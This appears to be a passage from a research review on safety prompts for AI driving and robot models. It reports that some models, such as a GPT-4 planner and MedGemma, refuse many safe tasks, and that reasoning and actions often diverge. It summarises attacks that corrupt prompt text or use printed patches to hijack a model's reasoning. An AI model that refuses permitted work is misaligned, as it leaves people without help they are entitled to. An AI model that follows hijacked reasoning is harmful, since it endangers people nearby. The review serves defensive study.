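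Exploratory results in *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of whether driving models follow instructions, suggest that avoiding a forbidden action and carrying out a useful alternative are separate abilities. A prompt that stops a dangerous lane change may still leave the car without a good plan.

Developers also train chatbots at length to refuse harmful requests, whereas many driving models learn mainly from recordings of normal driving, so even a direct command may have a limited effect. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting hazards into their path. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an instruction to stop at once raised the share of samples without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with letting the model write its own reasoning. The model still collided in more than half of the samples. For Alpamayo 2, no instruction changed the result by more than 2.6 points.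 A reminder to avoid collision risks is less specific than an order to stop, so it would probably have less effect.

### The cost of caution

There is little direct evidence on how much a safety prompt slows a driving model. The closest example is *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), in which general language models controlled a car in a highway simulator. The prompt put safety first and included the instruction to "avoid any action that risks a collision", which is close to Text-Scene. The models often avoided collisions more successfully than controllers trained by trial and error. But they almost never changed lanes, and one of them, Gemma 3, scored only 0.05 for speed in one test environment. The fastest language model had the lowest success rate.

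All these models had the instruction, so their results don't show how much of the caution came from it. A language model with no driving training might drive slowly without it. The conservative style prompt for SimLingo changed little, which suggests that a cautious sentence does little harm to a model's driving when the model barely responds to it.

Research on household robots shows more clearly that safety measures can block safe tasks. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, tested a prompt that made GPT-4 reason about safety before it planned a task. The planner rejected 85 per cent of unsafe tasks, compared with less than 10 per cent for ordinary planners. However, it also refused up to 40 per cent of safe tasks and completed only 32 per cent of them, compared with about 48 to 68 per cent for the ordinary planners. Some of the safe tasks were designed to resemble unsafe ones, such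 as microwaving a ceramic bowl rather than a metal one, so the refusal rate in everyday use might be lower. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a separate GPT-4 check on each step of a robot's plan also blocked many safe tasks.

The same prompt can affect models very differently. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, added self-reminders to 17 language models that planned the actions of a simulated hospital robot. They chose models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80 per cent of responses to harmful instructions. The reminders reduced the average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. Refusals of harmless instructions rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, with no significant change overall. But refusals by MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, rose from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent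 of harmless instructions, which made it useless as a robot controller. A car maker would therefore have to retest a safety prompt on every new version of its driving model.

Collision counts alone can hide this drawback. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP's comparison of images with safety descriptions as a training signal for a simulated car. The car's controller never read the descriptions, so they were not a safety prompt. In the hardest setting, the share of runs with very high safety costs fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of runs had no safety cost and almost no reward for driving, compared with 5.2 per cent under ordinary training, so part of the improvement may have come from cars driving less. In the easiest setting, the share of runs with very high safety costs rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent.

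Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a crash. Suppose the prompt in the worked example adds needless braking in 8 per cent of clear frames, and a crash is really 1,000 times as bad as one needless brake command. The prompt is then worthwhile only if it prevents a crash more often than once in 12,500 frames, or about once every 1.7 hours of driving at two decisions a second. Attacks are surely much rarer than that, so most of the benefit would have to come from ordinary hazards that the model detects poorly, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

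## Do driving models do what the text tells them?

Driving models follow text instructions unreliably, and some of the newest barely change their path when given the opposite instruction. This limits safety prompts, which can improve a decision only if the text affects it. Rewording an instruction can still change how well a model drives, so adding a safety instruction may raise a model's score even if the model doesn't follow it.

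### One scene, two instructions

A car that turns left when told to may have been about to turn left anyway. *Language2Drive*, from October 2026, addresses this with a paired instruction test. The test runs the same scene twice from the same starting state, telling the car once to turn left and once to go straight. Both actions are safe and possible, and the pair counts as a success only if the car follows both instructions.

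Let a and b be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure in the two runs. The scores are then

single score = 100 × average of (a + b) / 2

paired score = 100 × average of (a × b)

A car that always turns left has a = 1 and b = 0 at every such junction, so it scores 50 on single instructions and 0 on pairs.

The test has 64 pairs of tasks in the CARLA simulator and 30 in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Each simulated task comes in three wordings, which makes 384 runs per model. The instructions cover turns, lane choices, speed limits, overtaking, named parking spaces and errands with several steps. To succeed, the car must complete the whole task safely. A planner with full knowledge of each scene completed both tasks in every pair, so every task is possible.

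| Model | Single score, simulated | Paired score, simulated | Single score, reconstructed | Paired score, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24 | 0 | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07 | 1.04 | 11.67 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 7.81 | 1.04 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Alpamayo2-Super | – | – | 13.33 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the six main models in simulation, 93.2 per cent of successful runs belonged to pairs in which the other run did not succeed. LMDrive had the highest single score but never succeeded in both runs of a pair. In the reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road, but it also completed no pair. SimLingo completed the only pair there, keeping to 3–7 km/h in one run and 8–12 km/h in the other.

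### How much of the failure comes from ignoring text?

The 93.2 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models rarely succeeded. If success with one instruction had no bearing on success with the other, about 91 per cent of successes would have no counterpart at these success rates. LMDrive's zero is also less striking than it seems. The model carried out 17 of the 128 simulated instructions in at least one wording, and 17 successes scattered at random over 64 pairs would produce only about one complete pair.

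Many of the failures also had little to do with language. At one junction SimLingo turned left as instructed under all three wordings of the command, but two of the runs failed because it drove unsafely. Under a looser standard that accepts roughly the right behaviour, SimLingo completed 35.94 per cent of simulated pairs, Alpamayo 1.5 30.73 per cent and LMDrive 18.23 per cent.

Stronger evidence comes from how far a model's predicted path moves when the instruction changes. One test on recorded drives used 441 pairs of opposed instructions, each instruction with its own reference path. The two reference paths differed by 3.96 metres on average, but the paths that four driving models predicted differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, less than a tenth as much. Both predicted paths were clearly closer to their own reference path than to the other one in at most 6 of the 441 pairs.

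The reconstructed scenes show a similar lack of response in the Alpamayo models, but not in every model:

| Model | Median distance between the two paths | Median speed difference after opposed speed instructions | Pairs completed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.15 m | 0.21 km/h | 0 |
| Alpamayo2-Super | 0.23 m | 0.46 km/h | 0 |
| SimLingo | 2.61 m | 3.51 km/h | 1 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 3.07 m | 4.36 km/h | 0 |

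Impromptu-VLA changed its path the most but still completed no pair, so a large change in path doesn't mean the model followed the instruction. The instruction came 1.7 seconds after the start and most tasks ended at 7 seconds, so the car had only about five seconds to react.

### Instructions on real roads

Tests on recordings of human drivers had similar results. In *doPlan*, Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026) asked licensed drivers to watch recorded journeys and write what a taxi passenger might have said to produce them. The researchers then gave four driving models the correct instruction, an unrelated one from another drive, an altered one (such as "left" instead of "right"), or no instruction. The table shows the average distance in metres between each predicted path and the human driver's path over the next five seconds.

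| Model | No instruction | Correct | Unrelated | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.34 | 3.31 | 3.36 | 3.34 |
| AutoVLA | 2.66 | 2.78 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.86 |

Adding an instruction could increase a model's error, but the content of the instruction made little difference. Each of the three instructions increased Alpamayo 2.0's error by at least 25 per cent. A safety prompt could cause a similar increase if the model reacts more to the presence of text than to its meaning.

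The similar errors don't prove that the models ignored the instructions, because many of the passengers' requests concern something that happens later. In the cases that Roy and colleagues could match to the recording, the manoeuvre came a median of 24.6 seconds after the prediction began. A good driver who hears "turn left after the bridge" may do nothing different for the next five seconds.

They therefore looked separately at the roughly 27 turns that began within those five seconds. Alpamayo 2.0 moved towards the requested side in 49.3 per cent of predictions with the instruction and 48.0 per cent without it. Raising the model's guidance setting from 1 to 4, which gives the text more weight, increased the distance between its paths for original and altered instructions from 0.22 to 0.68 metres, but the paths didn't reliably move in the requested directions. AutoVLA's path did shift towards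 the named side, and the shift was largest when the turn was close.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, avoided the timing problem by testing models at the junction. They recorded 321 approaches to real intersections and froze each recording 15 and 5 metres before the stop line. At each point they asked for every legal manoeuvre, including those the driver hadn't made. The table covers only the manoeuvres the driver hadn't made. The gain is the improvement, in percentage points, over the model's prediction with no instruction.

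| Model and input | Followed at 15 m | Gain | Followed at 5 m | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31% | +2 | 27% | +2 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% | +8 | 10% | +2 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super after further training | 55% | +31 | 25% | +18 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% | +19 | 34% | +21 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command code | 78% | +54 | 89% | +77 |

Qwen-Drive takes a command code, such as "left", as a separate input alongside the sentence. It followed most of the alternative instructions when given both, but fewer than half when given only the sentence. The model can therefore make most of the manoeuvres, and much of the difficulty is in turning the sentence into an action. A safety prompt has to rely on the sentence alone, since there is no command code for "avoid collision risks".

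Alpamayo 2 Super was trained further on drives in which a navigation app had spoken each instruction before the turn. This training made the model much more responsive to alternative instructions, even though it had only one of its usual cameras and received black images for the others.

The car's recent motion also affects how much the model responds to the text. At the stop line, the retrained Alpamayo 2 Super gained only 3 points from an instruction when its input showed the car's real approach. The gain rose to 15 points when Martinez-Sanchez and Greer replaced that history with a parked car's, which changed both the video and the motion data. If recent motion has the same effect in an emergency, a model driving towards a hazard at speed will probably respond weakly to an instruction, because its recent motion biases it towards continuing.

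### The same instruction in other words

Rewording instructions affects LMDrive, which is surprising if the model makes so little use of them. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) drove LMDrive and a related model, BEVDriver, along fixed simulator routes with fixed traffic settings and changed only the navigation commands. They paraphrased some commands, made some vague and added typing errors to others. They also gave misleading commands to do something else, such as ignoring the navigation and turning right.

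| Change to the commands | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (driving score) | 70.40 | 35.63 | 70.20 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase | −14.94 | +5.11 | −8.98 | −5.59 |
| Vague wording | −15.18 | −7.10 | −9.76 | −17.65 |
| Typing errors | −14.37 | +9.44 | −0.53 | −6.12 |
| Misleading command | −33.64 | −4.40 | −32.50 | −14.25 |

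These results are consistent with the paired tests because driving errors can build up over a run. A slightly different path at a junction can take the car off its route, which ends the run and loses most of the score. So text can affect the outcome without controlling which action the car takes.

The results also make LMDrive's gain of 4.54 points from Text-Scene harder to interpret. Paraphrases and typing errors keep the meaning of a command, yet they changed the score by more than 4.54 points in all four LMDrive tests. On long routes, they raised it. With typing errors, the car completed 15.5 percentage points more of the route but drove no more safely, as its infraction score was slightly worse.

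The direction of the effect wasn't stable either. When Hamid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the altered commands instead of using templates, typing errors lowered LMDrive's score on long routes by 5.04 points, while paraphrases again raised it, by 7.98. Some of this is probably variation between runs, since LMDrive's long-route scores varied by 1.5 to 3.8 points in its developers' own tests. That variation is too small to explain the drops of about 15 points on short routes. Either way, a rise of a few points after someone adds a sentence is poor evidence that the model acted on the sentence's meaning.

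### One recorded path per scene

The likely cause is the training data. A recorded drive shows one path through each scene, and the instruction usually describes that path. If a car is already in the left-turn lane with its speed falling, the model can predict the turn from the images and the car's motion. The words "turn left" add almost no information, so a model that learns to ignore them can fit the data about as well as one that uses them.

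Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this limit mathematically for robot arms:

I(text; action | image) ≤ H(text | image)

The left side is the information that text and action share once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the text that remains once the image is known. If the image always reveals the instruction, the right side is zero and the training data contain no further link between text and action for the model to learn.

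Their experiments match the formula. A robot model trained without any text succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that had the instructions. In another set of tasks, where the same arrangement of objects could call for several different actions, the model without text succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time and the model with text 97.4 per cent. Models can evidently learn to use instructions when the training data make them necessary.

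In *Cartender*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in driving models. When they gave LMDrive instructions from the wrong scenes, its waypoint error rose by only 0.011. Removing the instruction moved its predicted path by 0.178 metres. When they kept the scene fixed and swapped between two feasible instructions, LMDrive fulfilled both in 3.2 per cent of pairs. These results fit the explanation, but LMDrive could also be distinguishing the instructions and then failing to carry one of them out.

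In the formula, the uncertainty about a fixed safety prompt is zero whatever the image shows, because the prompt never varies. A developer who puts "avoid collision risks" at the start of every training example therefore teaches the model nothing about how the prompt should change its driving. To give the prompt an effect, the developer would have to train the model on similar scenes with and without it, and pair the prompt with more careful driving.

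An attack can make a model less likely to follow the text by making the image contradict it. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm instructions such as "move upward" and varied the camera image. The arm went in the instructed direction in 98 per cent of movements with the matching image and 63 per cent with no image. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, the share fell to 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from chance. A safety prompt faces a similar conflict when an altered image shows a clear road, although no attacker designed the images in this experiment.

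### Training with more than one path

The obvious remedy is to train a model on several instructions and paths for the same scene. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in CARLA for *SimLingo*. They saved the positions and speeds of the vehicles in each recorded scene, then calculated other paths the car could have taken, such as ones where it changed lane, sped up or drove towards a traffic cone. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. They gave each new path a matching instruction and a label for whether it was safe.

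Half of SimLingo's training examples came from these alternative paths. A marker in the prompt selects one of two modes. In the first, the model predicts the instructed path even if it is dangerous, so that researchers can test its language understanding. In the second, it has to reject unsafe instructions.

SimLingo responds more to text than LMDrive. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, removing the instruction moved SimLingo's path by 2.51 metres, and the model fulfilled both instructions in 50 per cent of pairs. Its paired score was far lower, at 1.04, in the simulated half of *Language2Drive*, where it had to complete each task without a safety failure. The comparison with LMDrive doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models differ in many other ways and were tested differently.

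Cartender makes a cleaner comparison and uses real recordings. A vision-language model proposes other manoeuvres for a recorded scene and instructions that would call for them. Software turns the proposals into paths and discards those that break rules on motion and comfort. Instructions that don't suit the scene, such as one to turn where there is no side road, serve as negative examples. The next table shows how often both instructions in a pair succeeded as the researchers added each part. The last column covers instructions about how to perform a manoeuvre, such as how hard to brake.

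| Training | Both manoeuvres carried out | Both details carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | 23.67% | 3.13% |
| With alternative paths | 39.50% | 9.03% |
| With a check that the instruction suits the scene | 45.83% | 12.85% |
| With a reward for matching the instruction | 57.00% | 35.07% |

Alternative paths alone raised success on manoeuvres by nearly 16 percentage points, with the same basic model and amount of training. This is the best support for the idea that single recorded paths cause much of the problem. However, the result is only for predicted paths, which the model never had to drive.

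The check on whether an instruction suits the scene controls how much the text can alter the path:

output = (output without text) + g × (output with text − output without text)

The value of g, which lies between 0 and 1, is the model's confidence about which manoeuvre the text requests, multiplied by its estimate of how well the scene supports that manoeuvre. With the check, Cartender carried out 14.18 per cent of unsuitable instructions, down from 53.36 per cent without it. But in a separate test, the check also reduced the share of suitable instructions that Cartender followed, from 61.6 per cent to 43.8 per cent.

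A check of this kind could weaken a safety prompt. "Avoid collision risks" doesn't name a manoeuvre, so the model might have little confidence in its meaning and set g close to zero. The estimate also depends on the camera images, so an attacker who can alter them might be able to make a sensible instruction to brake look unsuitable. Chen and colleagues tested neither general safety sentences nor attacked images, so both effects are only possibilities.

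### When an instruction is dangerous

Following text more closely would also be a hazard if the text were dangerous. An appendix to *Language2Drive* tests this with six cases. Two ask the car to park in an occupied space. The others ask it to overtake unsafely, to follow another car less than a second behind, to drive at 50 km/h or more despite a lower limit, and to cut in dangerously. The right response is to refuse in two cases, to find a safe fallback in two, and to carry out a safer version of the request in two.

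| Model | Safe runs, of 6 | Dangerous request carried out | Correct refusals, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OneVL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No model completed a fallback or a safer version in any of the 24 attempts. The models carried out the dangerous request in only 3 of 36 runs, but only 7 runs were safe, so most of the danger came from the driving itself rather than from obeying the request. SimLingo never did what it was asked and never drove safely, despite being trained to reject unsafe instructions.

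LMDrive's good result may have more to do with its general hesitation than with refusing. On 24 ordinary routes, it kept the largest safety margin of the six models, 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for SimLingo. But it scored only 0.27 for making progress, compared with SimLingo's 0.77. The six cases had no harmless versions for comparison, so the results can't distinguish a refusal from LMDrive's usual hesitation.

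### Could hazard notices explain LMDrive's gain?

LMDrive was trained with hazard notices, which might make it respond to a safety prompt. Shao and colleagues added 464,000 notices to its 64,000 training clips, then removed most of the notices. A notice appeared when something went wrong in the simulator, such as the car in front braking suddenly, a person stepping out from a hidden spot or another vehicle running a red light. Typical examples are "Watch for walkers up front" and "Just a heads up, there's a bike ahead".

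The problem of the single recorded path applies only partly to notices. A notice adds nothing when the image shows a pedestrian clearly. But if the pedestrian is small or half hidden, the notice alerts the model to a hazard it might otherwise miss, and the recorded driver's braking confirms the hazard. LMDrive could therefore learn to associate notices with danger ahead.

The test with notices supports this. In a second version of the model, notices cut collisions with vehicles from 0.30 to 0.15 per kilometre and red-light violations from 1.18 to 0.56, and the car got stuck no more often than without them. This is a much clearer response than LMDrive shows to navigation commands in paired tests.

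If LMDrive treated Text-Scene as a notice, it would drive as though a hazard were always near, which could make up for some of the camera evidence lost to an attack.

But there are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Unlike a notice, Text-Scene doesn't name a hazard. LMDrive's training covered 56 instructions, each in eight phrasings, and even paraphrases of navigation commands can change its score by 15 points. The gain could be another effect of unfamiliar wording, and the available figures don't favour either explanation.

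Testing false notices would help to separate the explanations. Shao and colleagues gave notices only when there was a hazard, so their test doesn't show what LMDrive does when a notice is wrong. If "watch for walkers" slowed the car on an empty road, and Text-Scene slowed it by a similar amount, the notice explanation would become much more credible. It would also mean that the prompt worked as a constant warning, even when there was no hazard.

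### From manoeuvres to caution

Most of these tests use commands to turn, change lane or go to a particular place. A request for caution could be easier to follow, because the model only has to drive a little more slowly or leave a little more room, without identifying a street or a parking space. An imperfect response might still prevent a crash. A low paired score on parking instructions is therefore little evidence of how well a model would respond to a request for caution.

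In other ways, an instruction to be cautious is harder to follow. "Turn left" describes one action, but "avoid collision risks" requires the model to identify the risk and decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. A request for caution also has to stay in force for the whole journey without stopping the car on clear roads, while a turn command applies at a known junction. Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a slow truck despite a much simpler prohibition of this type, "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck".

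Instructions about speed are the closest available substitute, and the results are also poor. *Language2Drive* uses recorded drives to test 241 pairs of instructions, either to stop or go, or to drive slowly or at normal speed. The best model followed 38.38 per cent of the single instructions, but it followed both instructions in only 3 of the 241 pairs (1.24 per cent). It could often produce the right speed but hardly ever changed it when the instruction changed.

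Stronger wording in a real emergency may have more effect, as the order to stop did for Alpamayo 1.5 in the *ReactBench-AD* tests. But opposite speed instructions changed that model's speed by only 0.21 km/h. If a standing request for caution changed it by the same amount, it would shorten a hard stop from 50 km/h by roughly 10 centimetres.

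## Does asking for consistent reasoning protect the decision?

Asking for consistent reasoning probably does little to protect a driving decision. A driving model can misperceive the road and still reason consistently from that error, and its path may not follow its reasoning. Text-Chain's small gains are weak evidence that consistent reasoning helps, because the largest was on LMDrive, which outputs waypoints without writing out any reasoning. Better agreement between written steps can't explain that gain.

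Asking for consistency could make the model's statements about what is there, what will happen next and what to do agree with one another. It could also make the car's path agree with those statements. If only the statements agreed, the model's explanations would improve but the car would drive exactly as before.

### A consistent mistake

The model in the earlier example reads a red light as green, expects crossing traffic to wait and plans to drive on. Instructing it to be consistent does not correct the plan, because the only error is in perception and the later steps follow consistently from it.

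Asking for consistent reasoning could even do harm. A less consistent model might write that the light is green but still plan to brake because the image also shows a van entering the junction. Braking is right, even though it contradicts what the model wrote about the light. A prompt that made the plan match the green light could cause the car to drive on and hit the van.

The order of the steps makes this worse, because a language model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change the word "green". It can add a correction later, but a request for consistency doesn't specify which of two conflicting statements to give up. The model might keep "green" and write that the van is about to stop.

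### When a check can help

A consistency check can help when the attack damages one step and leaves evidence against it in another frame, camera view or step. In the example, moving cross traffic is evidence that the light is really red. Let k be how many times likelier moving cross traffic is when the car's own light is red than when it is green. If the light's appearance and the traffic are independent evidence about the true colour, then

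odds of red from both = odds of red from the light's appearance × k

The numbers below are invented.

| What the attack changes | Odds of red from the light | k | Probability of red from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light, weakly | 1 to 9 | 20 | 69% |
| The light, strongly | 1 to 99 | 20 | 17% |
| The light, weakly, and the crossing cars | 1 to 9 | 1 | 10% |

The model can use cross traffic to correct its misreading of the traffic light only if the attack on the light is weak and the cars remain visible. Even then, a prompt asking for consistent reasoning helps only if the model wasn't already considering the light and the cross traffic together.

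Attackers can also remove the contradicting evidence. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to attack DriveLM's model and, in the second round, Dolphins as well. Each scene had six camera images, and the organisers note that changing one region may leave enough information elsewhere for the model to answer correctly. In the leading entries they examined, attacks designed across all the views worked better than attacks on each view separately.

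Comparing camera views is more promising against a printed patch than against noise in every image, because only some cameras can see the patch. The model could also compare the current images with frames from before the patch came into view. But a traffic light may appear only in the front cameras, and the side cameras can then help only indirectly, by showing the cross traffic.

### Corrupted text

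Even if the reasoning is consistent, the path may not follow it. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested this by corrupting the text input of two NVIDIA models while leaving the camera images unchanged. Alpamayo 1, the public release of Alpamayo-R1, learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own outputs.

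The researchers corrupted the text by changing capital letters, scrambling words and adding character errors, but kept the intended meaning. On 195 recorded scenes, they tried up to 100 corruptions per scene and counted the scene as a success if any of them worked. In 50 simulated drives, they applied one random corruption each time the driving model ran. A language model compared the driving model's reasoning for corrupted text with its reasoning for clean text, checking the object named, that object's relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned action.

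| Result of the corruption | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changed overall, recorded scenes | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Path error rose by more than 1 m, recorded scenes | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Position error rose by more than 0.5 m for at least four steps, simulator | 72% | 48% |
| Position error rose by more than 3 m for at least four steps, simulator | 32% | 20% |

The study's headline figure, 89 per cent, is for changes to the stated relation between the car and the object in Alpamayo 1's reasoning. It comes from the recorded scenes, where the attacker had up to 100 tries. The simulator figures for reasoning are less certain, because the main results give 48 to 62 per cent for Alpamayo 1, while an appendix that appears to use the same criterion gives 78 to 90 per cent.

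Changes in the path were associated with much more danger than changes in reasoning. In the recorded scenes where corruption changed Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning, its collision rate was 0.85 percentage points lower than with clean text. In the scenes where corruption changed the path, the rate rose by 5.81 points to 15.56 per cent. For Alpamayo 1.5, the rate did not change in the first group of scenes and rose by 10.68 points in the second. In the simulator, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions, and both models left their lane or the road between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds earlier on average.

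How much the reasoning changed was only weakly related to how much the path changed, although the parts of the reasoning tended to change together. A model can evidently give a new, internally consistent explanation and still drive much as before, or give almost the same explanation and drive differently.

Clean instructions with malicious content had little effect on Alpamayo 1's reasoning or path. The reasoning changed by only 0.08 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and path error fell slightly, from 0.93 to between 0.84 and 0.88 metres. This fits the weak responses in paired instruction tests. If a clear instruction to drive badly has little effect on the model, a clear request to reason consistently may also have little effect.

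A longer prompt also gives an attacker more text to corrupt. When the input grew from 12 to 51 tokens, the success rate of attacks aimed at changing Alpamayo 1's path rose from 15.4 to 53.0 per cent. The normal prompt has 29 tokens, so adding a safety prompt of one or two sentences could nearly double its length. The added text increases the risk only if the attacker can corrupt it. Speech recognition errors would corrupt a passenger's request but not a sentence stored in the car's software.

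Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a rule-based text cleaner. It puts the text in lower case, removes stray symbols and extra spaces, matches damaged words to a small fixed vocabulary and restores basic formatting. On recorded scenes, it reduced the success rate of attacks meant to change the overall reasoning from 83.6 to 42.8 per cent and weakened attacks on the path.

The remaining 42.8 per cent is surprisingly high for text that should be close to the original. Some of these successes may come from random variation in what the model writes. Running the clean text up to 100 times per scene would show how many. The cleaner's clear advantage over a safety prompt is that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But it can't repair an altered camera image or detect a false instruction that is spelled correctly.

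### Steering a robot through its reasoning

When a model's actions depend on its reasoning, a camera attack can change the actions by changing the reasoning. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three robot-arm models and a printed patch on the table. The user's instruction stayed the same, but the patch altered the model's intermediate reasoning and drew the robot towards a different object. In 15 physical trials with one model, the patch took over at least one reasoning step in 13, and the robot completed the attacker's task in 5.

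The actions depended on the reasoning more in some models than in others. When Huang and colleagues gave one model, GraspVLA, the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another, it completed the task in the reasoning 94.2 per cent of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. In the other two models, the reasoning and the instruction had roughly equal influence. GraspVLA's "reasoning" is a box around the target object and a position for the gripper, which is much closer to an action than a sentence about traffic is.

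In a model like GraspVLA, the attack is more effective when the decision follows faithfully from the reasoning. In a car, a safety prompt that made the path follow the reasoning more closely would help if the reasoning was right and the path was wrong, but it would increase the danger if the attack had affected the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also tested a consistency check outside the model, which compares the user's instruction with the target in the robot's reasoning. Depending on the model, the check rejected 87 to 93 per cent of attacks but also 13 to 23 per cent of harmless runs. It works because the patch makes the robot pursue something the user didn't ask for. In the red-light example, the model plans to go straight on, as the passenger wants, so the same check would detect no mismatch.

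### Does the reasoning cause the path?

In some driving models the written reasoning can't affect the path, so asking for better reasoning can't improve the path by improving the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that produce the text and the path from the same visual features without feeding the text into the path. It warns that such text may explain the action after the fact.

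Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models in which reasoning can influence the path. They kept the images fixed, edited the model's written reasoning and measured how far its path moved. To remove the effect of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table shows the average movement in metres.

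| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, but at most a fifth as much as to losing its cameras. That comparison may understate the effect. If a model followed a change from "nudge right" to "nudge left", its path might move by only about a metre, so 0.64 metres is not obviously small.

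Alpamayo does less well when its unedited reasoning is checked against its path. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes. Alpamayo 1's did in 59 of 121. Both rates are close to chance. A bend in the road could hide a small nudge, so some of these mismatches may not be real contradictions. Still, the median endpoints of the paths Alpamayo 1.5 described as "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart.

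AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet on the same dataset, replacing its decision with one from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. The reasoning and the path probably both follow the driving command, so high agreement between them is not evidence that the reasoning controls the car.

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. The researchers built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning, then trained versions of one model without the reasoning, the images or the text describing the car's motion and route. The scores below are for three-second plans, on a scale from 0 to 100.

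| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route text, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion or route text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The text about motion and route strongly affected the plan, but neither the reasoning nor the images improved it. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. When they reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, every output they inspected combined correct reasoning about the scene, such as a decision to turn left, with a planned path in the opposite direction.

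These scores partly reflect how easy it is to predict three seconds of driving from a car's recent motion. The other traffic in the closed-loop test also didn't react to the car. But the results show how a test of defences can mislead, because a model that ignores its cameras would be almost immune to image noise even though it would fail to see a child in the road.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It tested 13 models on questions about what causes a car to act as it does, and found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and path error (−0.1). With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for its behaviour did not change its path, but this was tested on only one scene. The larger test by Manalu and colleagues shows that such edits do move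 its path on average.

### Training for agreement

Developers can reward a model for making its reasoning and path agree. In *Alpamayo-R1*, software converts the predicted path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the written reasoning. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA tested this reward, together with rewards for good reasoning and safe paths, on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

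| Training | Reasoning quality, 0 to 5 | Agreement, 0 to 1 | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When only the reasoning was rewarded, it improved but agreed less with the path. A prompt that asks for careful, consistent reasoning could have the same result, since it also acts on the reasoning and doesn't penalise a path that departs from it.

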